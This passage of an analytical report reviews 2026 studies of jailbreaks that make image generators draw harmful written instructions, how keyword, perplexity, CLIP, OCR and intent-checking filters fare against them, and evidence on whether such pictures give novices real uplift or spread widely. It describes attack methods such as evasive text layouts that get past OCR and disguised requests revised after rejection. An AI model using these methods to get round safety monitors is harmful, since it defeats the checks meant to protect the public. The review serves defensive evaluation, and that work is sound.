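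Ying and colleagues measured only whether the text matched the request and was harmful, not whether it was accurate. Their volunteers applied the same two criteria as GPT-4o, so the 92.5% agreement shows that GPT-4o applied them much as people did. It does not show that either could distinguish a working procedure from a plausible but made-up one. Testing that would require questions with known answers or reviewers who know the subject.

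## What safeguards catch

A safeguard can fail by letting something harmful through or by stopping something harmless. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. A filter that blocked every request would have perfect recall, so neither number means much without the other. Attack studies mostly report recall, since they are designed to show that attacks work.

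Xie and colleagues tried five kinds of filter against their own attack, using AdvBench goals and GPT-Image-2.

| Filter | What it checks | Share of the attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | The request | 5% |
| Perplexity filter | The request | 4% |
| CLIP filter | The picture | 5% |
| Q16 | The picture | 22% |
| OCR and a text classifier, ordinary layout | The words in the picture | 91% |
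| OCR and a text classifier, most evasive layout | The words in the picture | 19% |

Only the filter that extracted the words from the finished picture caught most instances of the attack, and only when the layout was ordinary.

### Filters on the request

A keyword filter blocks requests that contain listed terms, which an attacker can avoid. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a language model finds the request. For a text made of units x₁, …, xₙ,

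perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the language model gives each unit after the ones before it. Some early attacks on chatbots added strings of gibberish, which have a very high perplexity. In Xie and colleagues' attack a language model writes the requests, so they read like ordinary prose and get ordinary scores.

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models trained to label harmful text, so they don't depend on particular words. Ying and colleagues tested both against their attack and found that they helped little. With Llama Guard 2 in place, the attack still succeeded on 69% of the MaliciousInstruct goals on Qwen-Image, compared with 71% without it. The classifier may have blocked more requests than that small drop implies, because the attack can revise a request after a rejection, as a real attacker could.

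Two other defences rely on small changes being enough to break a jailbreak. SmoothLLM randomly changes copies of a request and goes by what most of the copies produce. JailGuard also alters the request, then compares the results and treats large differences as a sign of an attack. Both can work against an odd string of characters that fails when one character changes. But Ying and colleagues' requests are fluent descriptions that keep their meaning after small changes, so the results stayed much the same and JailGuard classified the requests as innocent.

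### A language model that judges intent

Ying and colleagues also built a defence. Before the generator starts, a general-purpose language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives the request with instructions to infer what the user really wants. It blocked 64 of 100 requests from their attack on text and 78 of 100 from I2P, the set of supposedly unsafe image requests that Jin and colleagues relabelled. It also blocked 3 of 100 harmless photo captions and 1 of 100 harmless exam questions.

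Ying and colleagues take the lower figure as evidence that text-seeking attacks are stealthy. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only a few percent of the time, so it probably isn't just luck. But the two sets of requests differ in disguise as well as in the kind of harm. A program wrote the attack's requests to hide their purpose, and nobody disguised the I2P requests that way for this test, so a fair comparison would disguise both.

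Jin and colleagues judged 36.3% of I2P safe or irrelevant. If Ying and colleagues' sample of 100 I2P requests was typical, only about 64 deserved blocking, so at least 14 of the 78 requests blocked were mistakes by that standard. The check may therefore block harmless requests more often than 4 false alarms in 200 suggests, at least when the requests sound a bit dark.

Even so, the check's 64% catch rate is much higher than Llama Guard 2's. If the check blocks successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, the attack's 68% success rate on Nano Banana Pro would fall to 68% × 0.36, or about 24%, close to the 21% for plain requests. That assumes one try per goal. With three independent versions of a request, at least one would pass the check about 74% of the time (1 − 0.64³).

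### Image filters built for scenes

CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and developers can turn it into a filter by comparing each picture with descriptions of unsafe content. Q16 is a classifier built on CLIP that labels pictures as inappropriate or not. In Xie and colleagues' test, the CLIP filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images and Q16 wrongly flagged 7%. Q16 caught 22% of the attack's images, so it was only about three times as likely to flag a harmful image as a harmless one.

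Q16 found every graphically violent picture in Kharlapenko and colleagues' test, though with many false alarms. The studies used different pictures, but the gap between 100% for violent scenes and 22% for written instructions is about what one would expect from a classifier that learned to recognize harmful scenes and was then shown pictures of text.

Ying and colleagues got similar results with four checks, including Q16. Another was LatentGuard, which looks for prohibited concepts in a model's internal representations. Its developers trained it mostly on requests for prohibited scenes, and Ying and colleagues think it failed partly because those requests have little in common with goals like fraud.

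LlavaGuard's failure was the most informative because it is a vision-language model, which can read text in images as well as recognize scenes. It reduced the attack's success on Nano Banana Pro only from 68% to 65%. Its developers built it to assess image collections for unsafe content, and Ying and colleagues attribute the poor result to this focus on visibly objectionable scenes. If they are right, a model that can read will still miss harmful writing unless its training and policy cover such writing.

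### Filters that read the picture

The most direct remedy is to extract the words from the image and check them as text. Xie and colleagues used EasyOCR, a free OCR program, and passed its transcript to Llama Guard. Only 9% of the attack's images got past this filter when their layout was ordinary. The researchers then tried four altered layouts that people could still read. Each got past the filter more than 60% of the time, and the most successful reached 81%.

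Given transcripts of the text in the pictures, a classifier from the Llama Guard family flagged 91% of them and missed 9%. This is more impressive than it looks, because the attack had already screened its requests with Llama Guard and discarded any that were still flagged after one rewrite. The generator wrote the harmful words after that screening, so the result is good evidence for checking outputs.

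The altered layouts probably caused more trouble for the OCR program than for the classifier. EasyOCR has to find the characters and put them in the right order, and Llama Guard can't recognise a harmful procedure in scrambled text. A current vision-language model might do much better, and both attack studies relied on one that could read such text. In Xie and colleagues' study, the judge, GPT-5, had to read the message to count an attack as successful. Ying and colleagues replaced the model that reviews their attack's images with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the success rate barely changed. They take this as a sign that several models could read the text.

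GPT-5 would have had a harder task as a filter than it had as the judge. As the judge, it received the attacker's original goal along with the image, which a filter would not. Someone who knows that a page is supposed to explain a fraud will recognise the fraud more easily than someone who sees what looks like a page from a consumer-protection campaign. The judge also was not tested on thousands of real consumer-protection campaigns, which a filter would have to let through. If GPT-5 had blocked every image it would have counted as a success, the measured success rate would have been zero by construction, so that figure would not show how well it works as a filter. A proper test would withhold the goal and mix harmful pages with innocent ones on the same subjects.

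### OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI's safety reasoning model is the closest thing in commercial use to such a filter. It checks both the inputs to the image tool and the finished picture. OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies instead of sorting pictures into fixed classes.

In April 2026, OpenAI described the filter ahead of the generator as a set of text classifiers. By September, it had switched to language models, added the joint check of uploaded pictures and requests, and described the monitor as trained to reason about "prompt intent" as well. These changes bring the design closer to Ying and colleagues' intent check, with the important difference that OpenAI also inspects the generated image.

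The April test makes it possible to see how well the layers complement each other. In instant mode, the image filter caught 87.3% of the violating images and the prompt filter would have caught 77.2%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss

(1 − 0.873) × (1 − 0.772) ≈ 2.9%

of the violating images. The actual figure was 3.9%. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 12.0%, and the actual figure was 12.5%. Two filters that apply one company's policies could easily have had the same blind spots, so this is an encouraging result. It covers all kinds of harm together, however, and the leaks in the September test varied widely by category.

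Biology is the only area where OpenAI describes a test aimed at informative images. An expert found that a few pictures from Images 2.0 were accurate enough that they might help a novice make a dangerous substance. In response, OpenAI wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy, which the monitor applies to all inputs and outputs. OpenAI kept this policy for Images 2.5 as a precaution, although neither of the new models reached the company's threshold for high biological capability.

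To test the monitor on this policy, OpenAI assembled 772 images "that fell into this risk category". It reports that recall and precision (the share of flagged items that really are violations) were comparable to those of its similar systems for text. That is enough images to measure a recall of around 90% to within about two percentage points, but OpenAI gives no figure for recall or precision. If all 772 images were violations, precision would be 100% however poor the monitor was, so either the set also contained harmless images or OpenAI measured precision on other material.

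OpenAI doesn't say how it made the 772 images or whether any had unusual layouts. This matters because in Xie and colleagues' OCR test, the choice of layout raised the share of images that got through from 9% to 81%. The monitor may handle unusual layouts much better, since it isn't an OCR program, but a test made only of tidy infographics wouldn't show whether it does.

Current vision-language models can read text in images, which older image classifiers largely could not, so a monitor built on one should close much of the gap those classifiers left. Published results don't show that this has happened in practice. Xie and colleagues' attack worked on GPT-Image-2 for nearly every goal, some months after OpenAI had described a monitor that checks every finished picture in ChatGPT. Perhaps the monitor did not check pictures from the programming interface in the same way, which would be a gap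 in coverage that OpenAI could fix quickly. Or perhaps it checked them and approved them, which would mean that it can read the words and still misjudge them, as the open models in Saha and colleagues' caption test often did.

OpenAI also uses the monitor's findings when it reviews conversations for biological misuse, so someone who eventually gets a prohibited image may still lose their account. This review should work best against people who need many attempts, but Xie and colleagues' attack did not need many.

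Filters have more to check in moving images than in still ones. OpenAI added animated GIFs with Images 2.6 in November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* site lists a separate system card for that version. The *Sora 2* system card (2025), for OpenAI's video generator, describes classifiers that check the request, the output frames, transcripts of the audio and descriptions of the scenes. Checking frames alone could miss an action that is recognisable only as a sequence, such as a shove that looks like an embrace in any single frame.

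### Changing what the generator draws

A developer can also train the generator, or the language model that directs it, to answer a harmful request with a harmless output. OpenAI did this with thinking mode and calls the approach "safe completions".

The September test shows a similar pattern between versions. On prompts designed to produce hateful images, OpenAI reports that harmless pictures rose from 82.7% of outcomes with Images 2.0 to 87.7% with Sunburst, one of the two Images 2.5 models. Blocked prompts fell from 16.9% to 11.9%, and unsafe images shown stayed at 0.36%. So about 5 in every 100 of these prompts went from being blocked to producing a harmless picture. OpenAI found both changes statistically significant using McNemar's test, which compares two versions using only the prompts on which their outcomes differ. It ran many such comparisons without adjusting for their number,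 so one or two of its significant results could be due to chance.

A harmless picture is usually better for users than a refusal, and it leaves fewer bad images for the developer's filters to catch. But the rewriting model has to recognise the request as harmful, so a good disguise can defeat the model just as it defeats a prompt filter.

It is harder to train an open generator to stop writing harmful words. Kumar and colleagues, who created a benchmark of offensive words called ToxicBench, retrained only the layers responsible for text, using pairs of pictures that were identical except for a harmless word in place of the offensive one. The method was only partly effective against slurs. It is also a poor fit for instructions because it works on individual words, and most sentences in a criminal manual consist of words that are also needed for harmless instructions, such as recipes and furniture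 assembly guides.

### Safety posters, medical leaflets and art

People who make safety material use the same vocabulary as people who want to cause harm. A poster about carbon monoxide has to explain how a generator in a closed garage can kill, and a leaflet on a common painkiller has to give the dangerous dose. A leaflet on breast self-examination needs a picture of a breast, which a nudity detector may block before any other filter checks the picture's purpose. A filter's false-alarm rate matters most for material like this, which published tests mostly leave out.

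Ying and colleagues took their harmless items from MS COCO, which contains captioned everyday photographs, and MMLU, which contains exam questions. A caption about a dog on a beach is easy to approve, and an exam question isn't a request for a picture. Four false alarms in 200 is therefore probably close to a best case. Even for items like these, the sample is small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

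OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no false-alarm rate. Both tests used only prompts intended to produce violations. In the September test, OpenAI counted every blocked prompt as "Unsafe Generation Blocked", though some might have led to a harmless picture. OpenAI could have made a first estimate in April, because its grader had judged 2,427 of the instant-mode images harmless. It reports how many of the other 685 images its filters would have stopped, but not how many of the 2,427.

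At OpenAI's scale of 4 billion images a week, a filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate request in 1,000 would stop about 4 million requests a week. False alarms also add up when filters are layered. If three independent filters each block 2% of harmless requests, together they block 5.9% (1 − 0.98³).

The rarity of harmful requests makes things worse. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the filter's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

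precision = (h × r) / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

A filter's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a hypothetical filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, 98.9% of its blocks are correct. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1% are. OpenAI's statement that its biology monitor matches its text systems on precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of images behind it. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published in November for a classifier of child sexual abuse images does separate offline tests from live use, and has a section on how to understand precision in live use.

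A better test of over-blocking would pair each harmful item with a harmless one on the same subject. Saha and colleagues did this with captions, and the open models they tested had trouble with the harmless versions, which suggests that over-blocking is a real problem for monitors that check text.

Counting refusals would also miss some legitimate requests that safe completions fail to meet. If a nurse asks for an overdose leaflet and gets a vague poster about taking medicine responsibly, the count would show no problem because the request wasn't refused. Reviewers would have to compare the picture with the request to see whether it includes the information the nurse needed.

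It is often unclear whether blocking a piece of art is an error. Blocking a painting of a battle would probably be a mistake under OpenAI's 2025 rules. But in its September test, OpenAI lists religious satire among the things its safeguards should protect against, in the same category as compromising depictions of real people. Blocking a cartoonist's religious satire would therefore count as a success in that test, even though the cartoonist would call it over-blocking.

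## Whether the written instructions would help anyone

Instructions in a picture can get past every filter and satisfy a study's judge, and still be useless to the person who asked for them. Uplift is how much the model increases a person's ability to do harm. It depends on whether the instructions are correct and on what else the person could have used. The most direct evidence on image generators comes from two checks OpenAI ran in 2026, which seem at first to disagree.

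### OpenAI's expert review and its exams

The April expert review led OpenAI to write its biology policy for images. The company had prompted Images 2.0 for material, such as infographics, that might help a novice make substances like biotoxins. A bioweapons expert judged that in "limited cases" the pictures were accurate enough to potentially help.

The review is good evidence that the generator sometimes gets dangerous technical material right, since a specialist read the pictures. But OpenAI doesn't say how many pictures the expert saw, how many were accurate, or whether the same information was easy to find elsewhere. Images 2.0 can search the web in thinking mode, so some of the accurate pictures may have repeated published material.

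In the September check, the two Images 2.5 models had to answer a set of exams inside pictures. OpenAI reported that both fell below its "High" thresholds for biology and cybersecurity.

The two findings can both be true because the expert looked for any accurate picture, while the exams measured the model's accuracy across a whole set of questions. Suppose a model draws 200 pages of instructions and gets 5 of them right. An expert would find five worrying pages, but the model would score 2.5% on an exam made of the same tasks. The September result therefore doesn't show that the April expert was wrong, or that Images 2.5 never produces pages like the ones that worried the expert.

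Grading only the final answer is also a poor test of instructions. A page of working could contain a usable procedure, end with the wrong answer and score nothing. An otherwise correct answer with one digit drawn wrongly would also score nothing. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested the models with thinking mode. If it didn't, the complete product might do better than the image models did alone. OpenAI also published no scores, so the models could have missed the thresholds narrowly or by a long way.

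### Good instructions that add little

An expert can judge an answer accurate without knowing whether it improves on a web search. In a study for Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and improvement over a web search. They had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used an unreleased language model, another had ordinary internet access, and a third planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which the model had helped write.

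The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model's help raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale and the increase was statistically significant, both for new plans and for revised ones. Experts also rated whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in the subject.

| Type of weapon | Instruction rated expert-level | Material uplift over web search |
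|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows have almost the same share of expert-level ratings but opposite results for uplift. Presumably people with a search engine could already write chemical plans of similar quality. OpenAI's expert made the kind of judgement shown in the middle column, but nobody has published uplift results (the right-hand column) for an image generator.

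"No" in that column means that any improvement wasn't enough to meet the rule. The revised chemical plans got a "No" even though the model improved some practical aspects of them. Amazon changed the model and its filters before release, and in a repeat of the study the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' predictions.

### Trials of novices with chatbots

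No published trial has given novices an image generator and measured what they could do with it. The closest evidence comes from chatbots, and the largest trial in a real laboratory found little benefit.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025. The companies' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that model producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

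So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The chatbot group did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the participants' notebooks to trace part of the result to mistakes in planning, where the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Many people had taken the result as a sign that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't get from written advice. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having chosen the right materials. Many of them had requested several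 options, and only 29 people went on to use the right materials with the right method. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so much of the failure came from choosing the wrong materials or method.

The 41% may slightly overstate the novices' ability, because people who worked out the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench. But the reanalysis makes it risky to treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

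Researchers also disagree about how much of a barrier inexperience is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says lone actors gain mainly information and help with problems, but their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that people can learn basic techniques in weeks and only expert judgement takes years. Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports both views. More than half of the internet-only group mastered growing cells, which Hong's team had expected to be hard, but hardly anyone in either group completed the whole sequence.

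Chatbots have helped people more in studies that test only written answers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* highlighted the report's further claim that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' result, but AISI gave few details and said it aimed to release more of this work later.

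Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to work on at a computer. Access to chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a bit more than threefold.

A smaller trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) suggested that novices are much less capable. Twenty people without a science background each had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Half used Beam, Reflection AI's new open model, and half used Kimi K3, another open model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

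Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't establish that, because it had no comparison group working without a model. It shows that most people with no background made no meaningful progress in five hours, even with a capable chatbot. AISI's participants did far better, but the two studies used different models and scoring rules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift estimates across such different kinds of study.

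All these trials probably overstate what a single picture could do. Hong and colleagues' participants sent chatbots an average of 23 messages a day, and 60% of the participants uploaded images for analysis. They could ask the chatbot about whatever had gone wrong, while someone with only a poster has to work that out alone. A ChatGPT user can ask for another picture, but if the service refuses, they have only the first one.

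### Other sources of the same information

If a web search or a chatbot gives someone a procedure, a picture of the same procedure adds little. It might save some reading, but the person could have done the harm without it.

Part of Zhang and colleagues' study shows how much a chatbot's benefit depends on what other information people have. For one virology task, the researchers gave every participant the main scientific paper on the method. People without chatbots then scored 58% and people with them 53%, so the advantage seen elsewhere disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Still, the result is what one would expect if chatbots mainly help by finding and explaining things that a person has not yet found.

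Someone who wants dangerous biological information also has many chatbots to choose from. Reflection AI sent 398 high-risk biology requests to 13 open models. Three models refused most of the requests (Beam refused 64.6%, and two others refused 61.3% and 77.1%), but none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Some of the answers were probably wrong, since any substantive reply counted as a failure to refuse. But on a separate test about laboratory work with human pathogens, all 13 models scored above 31%, Reflection AI's benchmark for human experts.

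The safeguards on commercial chatbots have not been much of an obstacle either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with chatbots gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the safeguards, though some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it. A jailbreak that makes an image service write the same material would then give people another way to get what they can already get.

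Image generators would matter more as a source of written instructions if developers blocked the other ways to get them. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but jailbreaking one model for certain malicious requests took experts 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. If a company makes its chatbot that much harder to attack but leaves its image tool unchanged, attackers will turn to the image tool. Xie and colleagues believe such a gap already exists, although their comparison mixed up answering a request with copying it.

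Even then, the attacker could switch to an open model. They would need a picture from a commercial service only for material that is hard to find online, that open models refuse or get wrong, and that the commercial generator gets right. There may not be much material like that, but it could include some of the most dangerous. This is a reason for OpenAI's caution about biology even though its models scored below the threshold.

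A picture could also help if it conveyed something that text can't. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. The researchers suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, 172 of the 279 questions require an image.

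This is only a hint that drawings might help. The videos were free and available to both groups, and many presumably showed real people doing real procedures. A generated diagram is a still image that may not match the real equipment, and if it connects two parts wrongly, a novice may have no way to tell. Research on how people understand pictures with words is also relevant, but it mostly uses diagrams that someone has checked.

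Finally, an increase in ability doesn't produce an equal increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial in which chatbots made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only opinion, and the forecasters had overestimated both groups' success rates in the original trial. But it makes sense that harm would rise less than ability, since most people who become able to do something terrible don't want to do it.

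### One wrong quantity

AISI scores written procedures out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Such a procedure can be mostly correct and still fail. If a procedure has *n* details that all have to be right, and each has an independent chance *q* of being right, then the chance that the whole thing works is

qⁿ

If a procedure works only when all 20 of its details are right, and each has a 99% chance of being right, it works about 82% of the time. At 95% it works only about 36% of the time, even though a reader checking any one line would nearly always find it correct. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors aren't, but it shows why a page can look right to a judge and still be useless.

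Language models make roughly this kind of mistake in biology. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), an October test of whether models can plan a common kind of laboratory work, found that even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27% of the tasks that required a complete procedure. It and the other models rarely failed because they lacked basic knowledge. More often, the plan was nearly right but contained one error that would have stopped it from working, of a kind that an experienced biologist would routinely check for.

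Generating more answers helps only someone who can recognise a good one. With ten attempts per task, GPT-6 Astra produced at least one working procedure for 36 of the 50 tasks, but a novice would still have to pick out a working one from the ten versions. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that novices would choose badly but confidently, because participants with chatbots who reported complete confidence scored only about 45% on average.

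Even if the language model chooses the correct quantity, the image generator may also draw the wrong digit or leave out a decimal point. The text-reading judges in the attack studies would detect a garbled word but could miss a wrong number, because it is still legible. OpenAI's published tests do not separate these mistakes from gaps in the language model's knowledge.

How much an error matters depends on the crime. A fraudulent letter with a clumsy sentence may still fool someone, and a burglar can improvise if one step is wrong. Many of the goals in the studies by Ying and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues concern ordinary crimes such as fraud and theft, while the uplift trials are almost all about biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The results for biology could therefore make the posters in the attack studies look less useful than they are. But advice on ordinary crime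 is usually easier to find, so a model has less to add.

Developers cannot rely on errors as a safeguard, either. Errors will become rarer as models improve, and until then a wrong quantity can injure the person following the instructions or anyone nearby. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers may deter a determined user better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The risk seems to outweigh that benefit for dangerous procedures. Someone might follow the false version, and a picture can reach people who never saw the request and have no reason to suspect that the answer is deliberately wrong.

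### A trial with pictures

A better test than the ones so far would not be hard to design. Researchers could choose a harmless task that has a clear result and is difficult for beginners, such as building a working electronic circuit. They could then randomly assign people to use a search engine alone, a search engine with a chatbot, or a search engine with an image generator. Another group could receive the generator's instructions as plain text. Comparing the groups would show whether the generator helps more than search alone, how it compares with a chatbot, and whether the pictures themselves help.

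Such a trial would measure how useful the format is, but not how accurate the posters that jailbreaks produce are. To measure accuracy, specialists in fraud, computer security and chemistry could mark a sample of the images that the two 2026 attack studies counted as successes. They could also note how much of the correct material they could find in an hour of searching. Nobody would have to follow the instructions.

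## Whether text in images spreads further and is easier to follow

Xie and colleagues argue that instructions written into images may amplify harm because they "can be readily read and widely spread". They used GPT-5 to score the images, and the main text of their paper includes no test with human readers and no data on whether anyone would share such images.

An image amplifies harm only if it leads to more harmful acts than the same words would as plain text. For that, the instructions have to be correct, the image has to stay up on a platform that checks for harmful text, people have to share it, readers have to understand it, and someone has to act on it. Studies from medicine, marketing and education provide evidence on some of these steps, though none used harmful material.

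### How the steps multiply

The formula given earlier for harmful acts multiplies the number of viewers (N) by the share who understand the instructions (u), the chance that the instructions are correct (c) and the share of those readers who then act on them successfully (a). The number of viewers can itself be split up:

N = P × m × v

where P is the number of copies people post, m is the share that the platform leaves up, and v is the average number of people who see each remaining copy. All the numbers in this table are invented.

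| | Poster | Typed text |
|---|---|---|
| Copies posted (P) | 100 | 100 |
| Share left up (m) | 80% | 40% |
| Viewers per remaining copy (v) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total viewers (N) | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| Share who understand (u) | 50% | 40% |
| Chance of being correct (c) | 2% | 60% |
| Share who act successfully (a) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected harmful acts | 0.08 | 0.19 |

The poster reaches ten times as many people, and a larger share of them understand it, but it leads to fewer than half as many harmful acts because it is rarely correct. If the poster were also correct 60% of the time, it would lead to 2.4 harmful acts, more than twelve times as many as the text. Neither of the 2026 attack studies measured how often its posters were correct, so posters could lead to far more harmful acts than text or far fewer.

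The steps also affect one another. A post that spreads widely will probably attract more complaints, which lowers m, and reach more people with no interest in crime, which lowers a. Suppose that 1,000 people look for a set of instructions and one of them acts on it successfully. The instructions then spread to another 100,000 people who come across them by accident, each with a one in 10 million chance of doing the same. The audience is now 101 times as large, but the expected number of harmful acts has risen only from 1 to 1.01.

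### Getting past a platform's text checks

A platform that checks typed posts with a text classifier has to extract the words from an image before it can check them in the same way. Let t be the share of harmful typed posts that the classifier misses, and let o be the chance that OCR fails to produce a usable transcript. If the platform lets through every image it can't read, it misses

o + (1 − o) × t

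of the harmful images. Suppose OCR fails 10% of the time. A classifier that misses 5% of harmful typed posts would then miss 14.5% of harmful images, nearly three times as many. A classifier that misses 50% of typed posts would miss 55% of images, which is hardly any different. Putting the words in a picture therefore helps most on a platform that polices typed text well but reads images badly. It makes no difference in an end-to-end encrypted chat, where the service can't read either one.

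Xie and colleagues found that far more images got past OCR when the text had an unusual layout. They tested free software, not the systems of a live social network, so the result gives only a rough idea of how often a platform would miss such images. They also report no test of how easily people could read those layouts. A layout that confuses software probably slows people down too, so the images that are hardest to detect are unlikely to be the easiest to read. This somewhat weakens the argument, which needs images to be both hard to detect and easy to read.

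Platforms also have information that a generator's own filter lacks, such as reports from users. Once a moderator confirms that a picture is harmful, the system can compute a fingerprint of it and look for other copies. Someone can get around this by generating a new version of the poster, just as they could have a chatbot reword a typed passage. But most people who pass on a picture forward the copy they received, so a platform that looks for copies can trace ordinary sharing fairly easily.

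### What makes people share a post

The most careful experiments on sharing come from medicine. In 2016 surgical journals began posting "visual abstracts", single graphics that summarise a study's question, method and findings. These resemble the infographics that image generators now make, and researchers can test their effect by posting the same study with and without a visual abstract.

*A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Views* (Oska, Lerma and Topf, 2020) compared tweets with and without images for 40 articles from a kidney journal. The journal's Twitter account posted each article three times in random order, two weeks apart. One post gave only the citation, one added a figure from the article, and one added a visual abstract.

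| Average per post | Citation only | With a figure | With a visual abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 639 | 732 | 1,351 |
| Retweets | 0.95 | 1.30 | 3.68 |
| Clicks on the article | 8.13 | 6.68 | 8.95 |

Tweets with a visual abstract got roughly twice the views and nearly four times the retweets of tweets with the citation alone. Adding a figure helped much less, so attaching just any picture evidently isn't enough. Retweets per 1,000 views rose from about 1.5 with the citation alone to 2.7 with the visual abstract, which suggests that people who saw the graphic were more willing to share it.

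These ratios are large, but the average visual abstract got fewer than four retweets. Two of the three researchers also had large followings on social media, and they set no rules for their own tweeting about the articles. An earlier trial with 44 surgery articles had found an eightfold increase in retweets. Oska and colleagues suggest that the effect may have shrunk as visual abstracts became common, or that the surgery journal's visual abstracts were better. If novelty was part of the appeal, that part should be weaker now that people make billions of pictures a week.

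The citation-only posts are also a poor stand-in for typed instructions because they contained none of the study's findings. *Beyond Journals* (Hoffberg, Huggins and colleagues, 2020) offers a closer comparison. The researchers, who work at a research centre for preventing suicide among American veterans, posted 50 papers twice each, once with a visual abstract and once with a screenshot of the ordinary written abstract, so both versions were images of text but only the visual abstract had a design.

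The visual abstract gained a median of 148 more views and 2 more retweets than the screenshot. The difference in retweets varied widely, from 6 fewer to 14 more. In an exploratory analysis, people outside the centre's own research community retweeted the visual abstract 2.08 times on average and the screenshot 0.82 times. The account had a specialised audience, and like-minded researchers did some of the sharing.

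Twitter limited posts to 280 characters at the time, and an image is a convenient way around such a limit. But anyone with a harmful answer from a chatbot can take a screenshot of it without using an image generator. Hoffberg and colleagues' results suggest that a designed page would still spread somewhat further than the screenshot, which is the best support for what Xie and colleagues argue about sharing.

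A full page of instructions may not spread as widely as the visual abstracts did. Hoffberg and colleagues found that a visual abstract had no room for complex sentences, so they cut the words and conveyed as much as they could through pictures. Xie and colleagues' attack, by contrast, is designed to produce an image dense with procedural detail. A poster with enough detail to follow may be too crowded to attract the casual attention that made the visual abstracts spread.

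In Oska and colleagues' trial, however, visual abstracts did not significantly increase clicks on the article. *The Use of Twitter by Medical Journals*, a review of the literature, describes two further studies in which visual abstracts did not lead more people to read the full text. One suggested explanation is that readers felt they already had what they needed. These results would be less reassuring for a harmful poster, because it contains the whole procedure and readers don't need to click through to anything else.

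Marketing research finds that the effect of pictures on engagement depends on the platform. Yiyi Li of New Mexico State University and a co-author studied posts about air travel and sport utility vehicles. They found that including an image increased engagement on Twitter, even after correcting for how companies choose which posts get images. According to the Keller Center's summary of the research, *Using Images to Increase Social Media Engagement*, pictures with human faces raised measures of engagement by 38% to 291% on Twitter but had no such effect on Instagram. The researchers think faces are too common on Instagram to stand out. A page of instructions on Instagram would likewise compete with other images, so it could not gain much from being an image.

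None of these studies tested material that people might be afraid to share. Doctors can improve their reputation by retweeting a kidney study, but publicly retweeting a burglary manual could attract police attention. People who want such material may share it in private groups, where an attractive design matters less. Plain text has also spread well enough among them in the past. For example, a bomb recipe appeared online within hours of the Oklahoma City attack.

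### Whether pictures make text easier to understand

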